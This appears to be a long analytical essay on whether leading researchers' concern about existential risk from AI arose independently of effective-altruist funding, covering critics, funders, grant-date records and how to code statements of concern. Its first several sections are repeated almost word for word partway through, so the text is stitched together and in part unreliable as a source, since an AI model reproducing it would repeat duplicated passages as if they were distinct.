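# What the order of grants and statements shows about whether researchers' concern over AI risk was independent

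## The dispute, and three meanings of "independent"

Since about 2015, a small number of wealthy donors have paid for research, fellowships and advocacy on the danger that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Over roughly the same period, several of the most respected AI researchers began to say publicly that they take this danger seriously. Critics think the money explains much of the concern. Defenders answer that the leading researchers became concerned without being paid to. Grants and public statements are dated, so readers can check part of the disagreement, although the order of two dates proves less than either side tends to suppose.

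### The accusation and the reply

The best-known statement of the critics' case comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher. One of her newsletter articles is titled *Effective Altruism Funded the "AI Existential Risk" Ecosystem with Half a Billion Dollars*, which is more or less the whole claim. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how money and time can do the most good. Many of the donors belong to it or are close to it.) At the end of 2023 she restated the case in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, told readers to "follow the money", and traced that year's two open letters on AI risk to their backers. The letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models came from the Future of Life Institute, which by her account got nearly 90 per cent of its funds from Elon Musk. The Center for AI Safety,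 which she said got over 90 per cent of its funds from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, issued the letter that listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

She later raised her total to over $1 billion by adding $665 million that the Future of Life Institute had received. Her post survives in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*. The addition is doubtful here because money an institute has received has not necessarily reached any researcher. So large a gift is also hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent she attributes to Musk, which must cover a different period or exclude the gift.

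Politico extended the accusation to Washington. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In the article, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian objected to the movement's recruitment of students because "these are viewpoints that get locked in place for a long time". Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called it misguided to think that the funders or grantees act from "pecuniary interests", and said that the organisation also supports people who do not share its worries about catastrophe. A few months later VentureBeat interviewed people outside the movement and found considerable unease about its billionaire backing. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company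 Cohere, said that EA "doesn't seem to exist much beyond its AI focus these days". Cohere competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have received money from EA donors.

By 2026 the charge had reached the American government. A memo that circulated in the White House in September attacked EA as catastrophist and sectarian, according to Axios reporting relayed in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), and Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir,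 telling an interviewer that an ideology "has taken over the minds of our researchers". Criticism also comes from outside the right. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* attributes the movement's rise largely to the patronage of Silicon Valley's rich.

These different accusations need different evidence. Weiss-Blatt and Bordelon describe money that built organisations, paid staff and won attention. Sankar blames a creed and hardly mentions grants. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces the jobs, marriages, forum accounts and donations behind the summer 2026 calls for a slowdown. These links may show that people coordinated, but they cannot show how any of them came to be worried. An article in Fast Company Middle East makes the bluntest claim, that the story of AI annihilation "did not emerge naturally; it was engineered"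 by two movements. Almost none of the critics names a researcher whose views changed after a grant.

The defence also has a gap, since it addresses the charge against AI companies but not the one against philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, from autumn 2026, argues that experts with no tie to an AI company are as worried as those who have one, and that company leaders "were giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". It cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning (though Hinton had been at Google until he resigned in 2023). It also cites an October 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, discussed the risks of superintelligence years before he had a company to promote. This is a decent answer to people who say that AI firms invented the danger to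 sell their products, but a professor with no corporate tie may still hold a donor's grant. Amodei's partner in the 2013 debate was also Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people who gave the movement its worry about AI.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, gave VentureBeat a clearer example. His company, Gladstone AI, has accepted no philanthropic funding, and he said that American officials had been tracking AI risks on their own long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. But "AI risks" is a broad term, and a Pentagon policy on responsible AI need not involve any fear of extinction. Some of the movement's supporters credit it with more influence than its critics have proved. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an EA conference, said that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously".

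The defenders' best cases are individual researchers. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, stated his concern before he received his first relevant grant, whereas Bengio stated his after receiving one.

### The funders

Safety philanthropy, private giving meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, comes mostly from a few sources. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $4 billion for all causes, the largest share to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) puts Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety research at more than $270 million between 2016 and 2023. Weiss-Blatt's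 figure of half a billion is higher partly because she also counts other funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, has made grants since 2015, when Musk gave $10 million for research on AI risk.

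Whether these sums are large depends on the comparison. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies about $450–750 million for AI safety in one year, which is a lot for a field that barely existed in 2015. More will probably follow, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth to charity. In *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, estimated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, though not all of that is for AI.

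Open Philanthropy's own history slightly complicates the critics' account. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran it, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. One of his reasons, as Taillandier and colleagues recount, was that few of the people who should have been best able to judge the institute's mission endorsed it. He changed his mind in 2015, after talking informally with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public, and after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. So at the beginning some expert concern prompted the funding, though the letter came from an organisation inside the network.

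### Independent of what?

When defenders call a researcher's concern independent and critics deny it, they often have different things in mind. Three meanings are worth keeping apart:

- *Independent of funding*: the researcher would have held the concern even without the funder's money or the prospect of it.
- *Independent of the network*: the researcher did not take the concern from the people and organisations that the funders support.
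- *Evidentially independent*: the researcher's concern adds evidence beyond what other concerned experts have already supplied.

Marta Lind, an invented researcher, studies computer vision on a national science grant. In 2016 a colleague lends her some essays about machines that pursue the wrong goal. The essayist wrote them in his spare time, before any donor had heard of him, and now works at an institute that Open Philanthropy supports. Lind finds the argument sound and says so in a lecture. She never applies for safety money or expects any. Without any of these grants, she would still have read the essays and worried, so her concern is independent of funding. But it is not independent of the network, because she got it from a man whom the funders now support.

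Whether Lind's concern is evidentially independent depends on what she did after reading the essays. If she only found them persuasive, she adds one more competent reader's opinion that the argument holds to the many already given. If she then built a system and saw it develop the fault the essays predicted, she adds new evidence, even though she got the idea from them.

Lind would also fail the funding test if a donor had paid the essayist to write and he would not have written otherwise. Philanthropic money would then have produced her concern indirectly, and a search of her own grants would not show this.

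### What money might change

"The money changed her view" is also too coarse, because money might change at least four things: what a researcher privately believes, what she says in public, what she works on, and how strongly she stresses one danger over others. Any of these can change without the others.

People's public statements about AI risk often differ from their beliefs. Weiss-Blatt herself remarks that many signatories of the 2023 pause letter did not think AI posed an existential risk and signed to draw attention to other worries. A signature is therefore weak evidence of belief, whoever paid for the letter. People can also hide doubts about the risk. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who complained that Washington had skipped the question "Is there risk?" and who asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. This is one unnamed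 person, but if the account is accurate, money affected what the researcher said publicly without removing their doubt.

The choice of research topic is a separate matter. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that if he did, "I would stop getting funding". For him, ordinary research funding was a reason to avoid the subject. A graduate student in the same study had rejected the arguments about AI safety for a while, then took up the topic after thinking harder about the moral value of future people. Someone who saw only the student's change of topic, perhaps alongside a grant, could easily have mistaken the reason for it.

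Emphasis is the hardest of the four to assess. A researcher may worry sincerely about both biased software and extinction and, once funded to study extinction, talk about little else. Much of the criticism in Bordelon's article is about this kind of shift. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from the harms of existing systems, and she could be right even if no one's beliefs had changed. Statements and topics leave dated records, but belief does not, so an outsider has to infer it from the other three.

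### Why the origin of a belief matters at all

A grant may have caused a researcher's concern, and the concern can still be correct. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a toothpaste company pays for a study showing that fluoride prevents decay, fluoride still prevents decay. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* calls the ideas of effective altruism and related movements absurd, and expresses unease that so many of the people alarmed about AI come from them, but it grants that none of this shows AI to be safe. The Economist made a related complaint in a leader reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, saying that some critics of AI alarm "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball".

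A reader who can follow the technical arguments can judge them without asking who paid whom. Most readers can't, so they rely on experts. The origin of an expert's belief matters a good deal to these readers, because a warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to give it if the danger were not real. If a grant would have produced the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger, though the danger may still be real.

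People already reason like this, if roughly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity, Fortune (2026) counted it in his favour that he had given up his shares, since nobody could then say he stood to profit. Giving up the shares addresses only the question of money. Talking Points Memo picked up a report that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's "rationalist" scene, which overlaps heavily with EA. He might therefore pass the funding test and fail the network one, much as Lind does, although moving in a circle doesn't prove that someone learned their fears there. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complained that the coverage of Coxon's warning included remarkably little questioning of where it came from.

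## The dispute, and three meanings of "independent"

Since about 2015, a few wealthy donors have funded research, fellowships and advocacy on the danger that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Over roughly the same period, several of the most respected AI researchers began to say publicly that they take this danger seriously. Critics think the money explains much of the concern. Defenders answer that the leading researchers became concerned without being paid. Grants and public statements are dated, so readers can check part of the disagreement, but the order of two dates proves less than people on either side tend to assume.

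### The accusation and the reply

The best-known statement of the critics' case comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher. She lists among her newsletter articles *Effective Altruism Funded the "AI Existential Risk" Ecosystem with Half a Billion Dollars*, a title that is more or less the whole claim. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how money and time can do the most good. Many of the donors belong to it or are close to it. At the end of 2023 she restated the case in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, told readers to "follow the money", and traced that year's two open letters on AI risk to their backers. The letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models came from the Future of Life Institute, which by her account got nearly 90 per cent of its funds from Elon Musk. The letter that compared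 AI to pandemics and nuclear war came from the Center for AI Safety, which by her account got over 90 per cent from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

In a later post, which survives in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she raised her total to over $1 billion by adding $665 million that the Future of Life Institute had received. The addition is doubtful as evidence about researchers, because money the institute received had not necessarily reached any of them. So large a gift is also hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent she attributes to Musk, which must cover a different period or leave the gift out.

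Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One critic quoted in the article, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, said of the EA movement's recruiting among students that "these are viewpoints that get locked in place for a long time". Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was misguided to think that the funders or grantees act from "pecuniary interests", and that the organisation also supports people who do not share its worries about catastrophe. A few months later VentureBeat interviewed people outside the movement and found considerable unease about its billionaire backing. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that EA "doesn't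 seem to exist much beyond its AI focus these days". Cohere competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have received money from EA donors.

By 2026 the charge had reached the American government. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), citing Axios, reports that a memo attacking EA as catastrophist and sectarian circulated in the White House in September. Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, told an interviewer that an ideology "has taken over the minds of our researchers", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism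 Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). Criticism also comes from outside the right, and The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* attributes the movement's rise in no small part to the patronage of Silicon Valley's rich.

Each of these accusations needs different evidence. Weiss-Blatt and Bordelon describe money that built organisations, paid staff and won attention. Sankar blames a belief system rather than grants. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces the jobs, marriages, forum accounts and donations behind the calls for a slowdown in the summer of 2026. This evidence may show that people coordinated, but it cannot show how any of them came to be worried. Fast Company Middle East makes the bluntest claim, that the story of AI annihilation "did not emerge naturally; it was engineered" by two movements.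 None of these critics names a researcher whose views changed after a grant.

The defence also has a gap, since it doesn't address the charge against philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, from the autumn of 2026, argues that experts with no tie to an AI company are as worried as those who have one, and that company leaders "were giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". Its examples include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, although Hinton was at Google until he resigned in 2023. It also cites a debate of October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, discussed the risks of superintelligence years before he had a company to promote. This is a decent answer to people who say that AI firms invented the danger to sell their products, but a professor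 with no corporate tie may still hold a donor's grant. Another participant in the 2013 debate was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and The Standard's *Effective Altruism* explains that EA owes much of its interest in AI to his online following.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, gave VentureBeat a clearer example of independent concern. His company, Gladstone AI, has accepted no philanthropic funding, and he said that American officials had been tracking AI risks on their own long before effective altruists came to Washington. But "AI risks" is a broad phrase, and a Pentagon policy on responsible AI need not involve any fear of extinction. Some people sympathetic to effective altruism credit it with more influence than its critics have proved. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an EA conference, said that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still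 today take this issue very seriously".

The defenders' best evidence comes from individual cases. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, voiced the concern before the first relevant grant, whereas Bengio voiced it after.

### The funders

Safety philanthropy, or private giving meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, comes mostly from a few sources. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $4 billion for all causes, with the largest share going to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, put Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety research at more than $270 million between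 2016 and 2023. Weiss-Blatt's figure of half a billion dollars is higher partly because she also counts other funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, has made grants since 2015, when Musk gave $10 million for research on AI risk.

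Whether these sums are large depends on the comparison. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies something like $450–750 million for AI safety in one year, which is little beside the climate figure and a great deal for a field that barely existed a decade earlier. More is probably coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reckoned the pledges at $37.8 billion on the company's valuation of February 2026, though nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

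Open Philanthropy's own change of view slightly complicates the critics' account. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran it, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. One of his reasons, as Taillandier and colleagues recount, was that few of the people best placed to judge the institute's mission endorsed it. Open Philanthropy came to share the concern about AI risk in 2015, after informal talks with researchers and investors who had already voiced it publicly. Karnofsky also credited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. So at the beginning some expert concern led to the funding, although the letter came from an organisation inside the network.

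### Independent of what?

When defenders call a researcher's concern independent and critics deny it, they often have different things in mind. Three meanings are worth keeping apart:

- *Independent of funding*: the researcher would have held the concern even without the funder's money or the prospect of it.
- *Independent of the network*: the researcher did not take the concern from the people and organisations that the funders support.
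- *Evidentially independent*: the researcher's concern adds evidence beyond what other concerned experts have already supplied.

Marta Lind, an invented researcher, studies computer vision on a national science grant. In 2016 a colleague lends her some essays about machines that pursue the wrong goal. The essayist wrote them in his spare time, before any donor had heard of him, and now works at an institute that Open Philanthropy supports. Lind finds the argument sound and says so in a lecture. She never applies for safety money or expects any. Without any of the grants in this story, she would still have read the essays and worried, so her concern is independent of funding. It is not independent of the network, because she got it from a man whom the funders now support.

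Whether Lind's concern is evidentially independent depends on what she did with the essays. If she only found them persuasive, she adds one more competent reader's opinion that the argument holds, and many other readers have already said the same. If she went on to build a system and watched it develop the fault the essays predicted, she adds new evidence, even though she borrowed the idea.

Lind would fail the funding test as well if a donor had paid the essayist to write and he would not have written otherwise. Philanthropic money would then have produced her concern indirectly, and a search of her own grants would not show this.

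### What money might change

Money might change at least four things about a researcher: what she privately believes, what she says in public, what she works on, and how strongly she stresses one danger over others. Any of these can change without the others, so "the money changed her view" is also too coarse.

People's public statements often differ from their beliefs. Weiss-Blatt herself remarks that many signatories of the 2023 pause letter did not think AI posed an existential risk and signed to draw attention to other worries. A signature is therefore weak evidence of belief, whoever funded the letter. People can also hide doubts about the risk. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who complained that Washington had skipped the question "Is there risk?" and who spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding. This is one unnamed person, but if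 the account is accurate, money affected what the researcher would say openly without removing the underlying doubt.

The choice of research topic is a separate matter. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that if he did, "I would stop getting funding". For him, ordinary research funding was a reason to avoid the subject. A graduate student in the same study had rejected EA's arguments about AI safety for a while, and took up the topic after he thought harder about the moral value of future people. Someone who saw only that student's change of topic, and perhaps a grant around the same time, could easily have attributed the change to the wrong cause.

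Emphasis is the hardest of the four to determine. A researcher may worry sincerely about both biased software and extinction and, once she has a grant to study extinction, talk about little else. Much of the criticism in Bordelon's article is about emphasis. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from the harms of existing systems, and she could be right even if no one's beliefs had changed. Statements and topics leave dated records, but belief does not, so an outsider has to infer it.

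### Why the origin of a belief matters at all

A grant may have caused a researcher's concern, and the concern may still be correct. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Fluoride prevents tooth decay even if a toothpaste company paid for the study that showed it. *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, in Talking Points Memo, treats the popular versions of effective altruism and its neighbouring movements as absurd and is wary of how many people alarmed about AI belong to them, but grants that none of this shows AI to be fine. An Economist leader, also published in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, made the related complaint that some critics of AI alarm "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball".

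A reader who can follow the technical arguments could judge them without asking who funded the researchers. Most readers can't follow them and rely on experts. For these readers the origin of an expert's belief matters a good deal, because a warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to give it if the danger weren't real. If a grant would have produced the same warning either way, the warning is not evidence of danger, though the danger may still be real.

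People already reason like this, if roughly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity, Fortune (2026) counted it in his favour that he had given up his shares, since critics could not then say he stood to profit. That bears only on money. Talking Points Memo picked up a report that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's "rationalist" scene, which overlaps heavily with EA. He might therefore pass the funding test and fail the network one, much as Lind does, though being part of that scene doesn't prove he learned his fears there. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that coverage of his warning did very little to question where it came from. Reassurance deserves the same questioning. Sacks, who told CBS News that the mood was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*),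 has invested in some of the largest technology companies.

Suppose a researcher has both a safety grant and a public record of concern about AI risk. The grant may have changed her view, so that without it she would not be worried. She may have voiced or adopted the concern because she expected money for it (anticipation). The money may have sustained a view she already held, by making it harder to give up, or amplified it, by providing more time, staff or audience. Or the funder may have picked her because she was already worried (selection), in which case the concern explains the grant.

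## Compiling the dates of statements, contacts and grants

To choose among these explanations for a real researcher, we need a dated record of what she said, her contacts with funders and the money she received from them. Arguments about independence usually rest on only one statement and one grant. Her record is *statement-first* if she voiced the concern before her first relevant grant, and *grant-first* if she voiced it afterward. But a grant has several dates and a remark about AI can mean many things, so two careful people can find opposite orders in the same career.

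### Which date of a grant?

The dates associated with a single grant can be months apart. For its first grant round, in 2015, the Future of Life Institute issued a call for proposals in January, took short applications until March and full ones until May, announced the recipients in July and paid them in September (Kumar, 2016, *Grants Timeline*). "The 2015 grant" could therefore refer to any of several dates over seven months, and each bears on a different explanation.

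| Date | In the 2015 round | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | 22 January | Anticipation: from this day any researcher could hope for the money |
| First contact | Differs by researcher | Anticipation and selection; talking to a funder may also persuade |
| Application | 1 March and 17 May | Anticipation: this researcher did hope for the money |
| Award | Late June to 1 July | Selection, and whether winning the grant changed her view |
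| Publication | 1 July | Little about her; it gives outsiders a latest date for the award |
| Payment | 1 September | Amplification, and any change of view that came from the funded work |
| Renewal or end | Yearly reviews; 31 August 2016 or 2018 | Sustaining |

Renewals need their own line because the later years of a multi-year award are not guaranteed. In its FAQ for the round, *An International Request for Proposals*, the Future of Life Institute told applicants that a committee would review each multi-year grant annually and would probably end some, cut some and enlarge others. A researcher with such a grant has a reason every year to keep the funder satisfied.

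First contact is the hardest date to find. When Open Philanthropy announced $5,555,550 for Russell's new centre at Berkeley in 2016, it said it had discussed supporting his work with him several times before, but gave no dates. Contacts that didn't lead to a grant are even harder to trace. Such talks evidently happen, since Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* allows some teams to compensate people who gave a lot of time to them. About 300 researchers and groups applied in the 2015 round and 37 won. Open Philanthropy, which helped to assess the applications, noted that it could not share the rejected ones. The public record therefore would not show whether a researcher with no grants had hoped for one.

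Records of the same grant can give different award dates. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), Bengio's institute. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists the same grant in its own database. Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* dates the award to May 2017, but Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) dates it to July.

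If a member of Bengio's lab had first called AI risk serious in June 2017, her statement would come after the grant by Good Ventures' date but before it by Open Philanthropy's. Bengio's own order is the same with either date, because he voiced his concern after both. Neither date is the best one for the lab member. By the time of the award, Bengio had presented several research directions to the funder and told it that he could usefully spend $400,000 a year, so people in the lab may have known for some time that money was likely.

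Neither funder explains why the dates differ. Open Philanthropy generally doesn't pay grants itself. It approves a grant conditionally, notifies the recipient, and sends a formal recommendation to a partner such as Good Ventures, which makes legal checks and gives the final approval. That last stage typically takes about a month and occasionally three to six months or more. It could explain a two-month gap if Good Ventures had the later date, but Good Ventures has the earlier one. Open Philanthropy published its page in July, so its "award date" may be the publication date, but this is a guess. The safe entry is "May to July 2017".

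The notice of conditional approval probably matters more to a researcher awaiting a decision than any date in a database, because from that day she can more or less count on the money. Of roughly 200 grants that Open Philanthropy conditionally approved in 2016, over 98 per cent went through.

Other funders define their dates differently. The Open Society Foundations' help page *Approval/Award/Accrual Dates* defines the approval date as the day of the final approver's decision, the award date as the day a signatory signed the grant agreement, and the accrual date as the day the grant was entered in the accounts. The Ford Foundation publishes approval, start and end dates separately. A compiler who copies "award date" from several funders into one column may be comparing different events.

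The dates stamped on web pages are less reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, which describes Russell's 2015 grant, has a publication date of 1 February 2023. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), the announcement of 1 July 2015, has a "first published" date of 28 October. Taking the date of Russell's grant from the page stamp would place it more than seven years too late, which could make almost any record look as if the statements came before the grants.

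### Money that passes through other hands

Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 grant to the institute for its 2015 round to August 2015, but the money had an effect before then. Open Philanthropy told the institute around May that it planned to recommend at least $1 million, and settled the amount when the review panel met in late June. On 1 July the institute announced the winning teams and named Open Philanthropy as a source of their funding. The researchers therefore knew they had won before the official date of a grant that helped fund them.

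The institute then pooled Open Philanthropy's contribution with about $6 million from Musk and regranted the money. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes how the institute told a donor-advised fund whom to pay. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, here the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, from which the donor recommends gifts.) The fund paid universities, which passed the money to the researchers. A search for direct gifts from Musk or Open Philanthropy to a particular professor would therefore miss these grants.

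Russell's award of $342,727 was the largest of the 32 project grants in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The published documents don't show whether any of it came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that this round would have funded the additional proposals without its contribution, but it didn't identify those proposals. It mentioned Russell's project among the promising ones, but that doesn't establish that its money paid for the project. A fair entry for him would name the institute as the grantmaker and both donors as sources, without crediting either with the full sum.

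Recipients' own statements sometimes help to date grants and identify donors. Katja Grace, who ran a small forecasting project that won $49,310 in the same round, thanked the institute three days after the announcement. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) also named Musk and Open Philanthropy as the donors behind the grants.

A total that includes both Open Philanthropy's gift to the Future of Life Institute and the institute's gifts to researchers counts the same money twice. The institute's own totals also differ. The annual report gives $7.1 million and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million, while the individual awards in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. Much of this money was still unpaid at the end of 2015, since the institute spent only $2.9 million in total that year and most of its payments to researchers were first instalments.

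### What counts as a statement of concern

"She warned about AI in 2014" might describe a call for new laws or a joke about robots. A simple scale helps to separate them:

1. *Raises the question*: she asks whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, without giving an answer.
2. *Calls it a distant possibility*: she grants that it could happen but sees no need to worry yet.
3. *Calls it serious*: she thinks the danger deserves attention now.
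4. *Calls for action*: she wants research, regulation or a halt to some kind of development because of it.

Level 3 is a reasonable threshold for counting a researcher as "concerned". The record also needs denials, each researcher's exact words and the danger they had in mind, because people may demand action on something short of catastrophe. The open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in January 2015 argued that it was timely to study how to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,600 people signed it. The institute's call for proposals that month went much further, stating that creating human-level AI would be the biggest event in history and "might also be the last" unless people learned to avoid the risks. People who signed the letter endorsed its call for research, but their signatures don't show whether they agreed with this stronger claim.

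Accepting a grant is also not a statement of concern. In the July 2015 announcement, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon welcomed the chance to make robotic systems more transparent, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State wanted systems that behave cautiously when they meet something their designers didn't foresee. Neither quotation mentions extinction. Both researchers may have worried about it, but the grants don't show that they did.

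Grant applications should be marked separately from other statements, because researchers write them to please a funder. The Future of Life Institute evidently expected some applicants to recast existing research to fit its programme, since it warned them that it would not fund such work and called the practice "fishing for money". A statement about danger to humanity is therefore weaker evidence of belief in a grant proposal than in an unpaid lecture.

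Ideally, the person who codes the statements doesn't know the grant dates. Many remarks fall between levels 2 and 3, and a coder who knows that a grant followed a month later can easily read real alarm into a vague sentence.

### Setting limits on a change of mind

A researcher who sincerely called the risk serious in March 2014 believed it was serious by then, and might have believed so for ten years already. The earliest statement found gives only the latest date the belief could have begun, and further searching can only move that date earlier.

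An earlier statement of unconcern sets the other limit on the date. Suppose a roboticist tells a panel in May 2014 that worrying about superintelligence is premature, then calls the danger serious in a lecture in November 2016. His record should date his change of mind "between May 2014 and November 2016" rather than "2016", because the two statements don't show in which year it happened.

How much the order can show depends on whether the contact or grant came before, during or after this interval. If his first contact with a funder came in 2017, he had already changed his mind, though he might still have expected money. If he won a grant in 2013, he changed his mind afterwards, and was still unconcerned a year or so after winning it. If he applied in June 2015, the order is unknown and should be recorded as unknown. An interview from early 2015 could settle it, so looking for statements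 made inside the interval is more useful than looking for another warning from 2018.

This method assumes that he meant what he said on both occasions and changed his mind once. It also needs an actual statement of unconcern. A computer scientist who published for twenty years without mentioning extinction may never have been asked about it, so the start of her interval has to stay open.

The first funding may also predate the earliest grant found. Finding an older grant can change a record from statement-first to grant-first, just as finding an older lecture can do the reverse. The record should therefore list the places searched.

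Researchers often explain years later when and why they became worried. These recollections may be the only evidence of what they privately believed, and can include reasons that no document contains. But people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, and researchers can now take pride in having warned early. The record should include the date of the events and the date of the recollection. A recollection should not narrow the interval unless evidence from the time supports it, such as an email, lecture notes or a colleague's diary. It deserves more weight when it is unflattering, for instance when a scientist admits having ignored the question for years.

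Documents written at the time have their own weaknesses. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reported "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own. The date is reliable, but the funder was justifying a grant, and staff at Bengio's institute reviewed the page before publication. "AI safety" can also refer to problems much less serious than catastrophe. The sentence belongs in Bengio's record as a second-hand report, but it can't replace a statement of his own.

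### Ties other than money

Grants are a poor guide to whether a researcher was independent of the network, so advisory boards, conferences, co-authors and former students also need dates. Tallinn paid for the whole Puerto Rico conference that preceded the January 2015 letter, which had 79 participants. Attending didn't count as receiving a grant, but a researcher could have picked up the concern there months before the first award.

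Funders sometimes disclose such ties themselves. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that created Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, first published the account of the 2015 grant. That account, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), includes a section on relationships between GiveWell's staff and the people involved. One applicant was a friend of several staff and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The later copy on Open Philanthropy's website omits this section.

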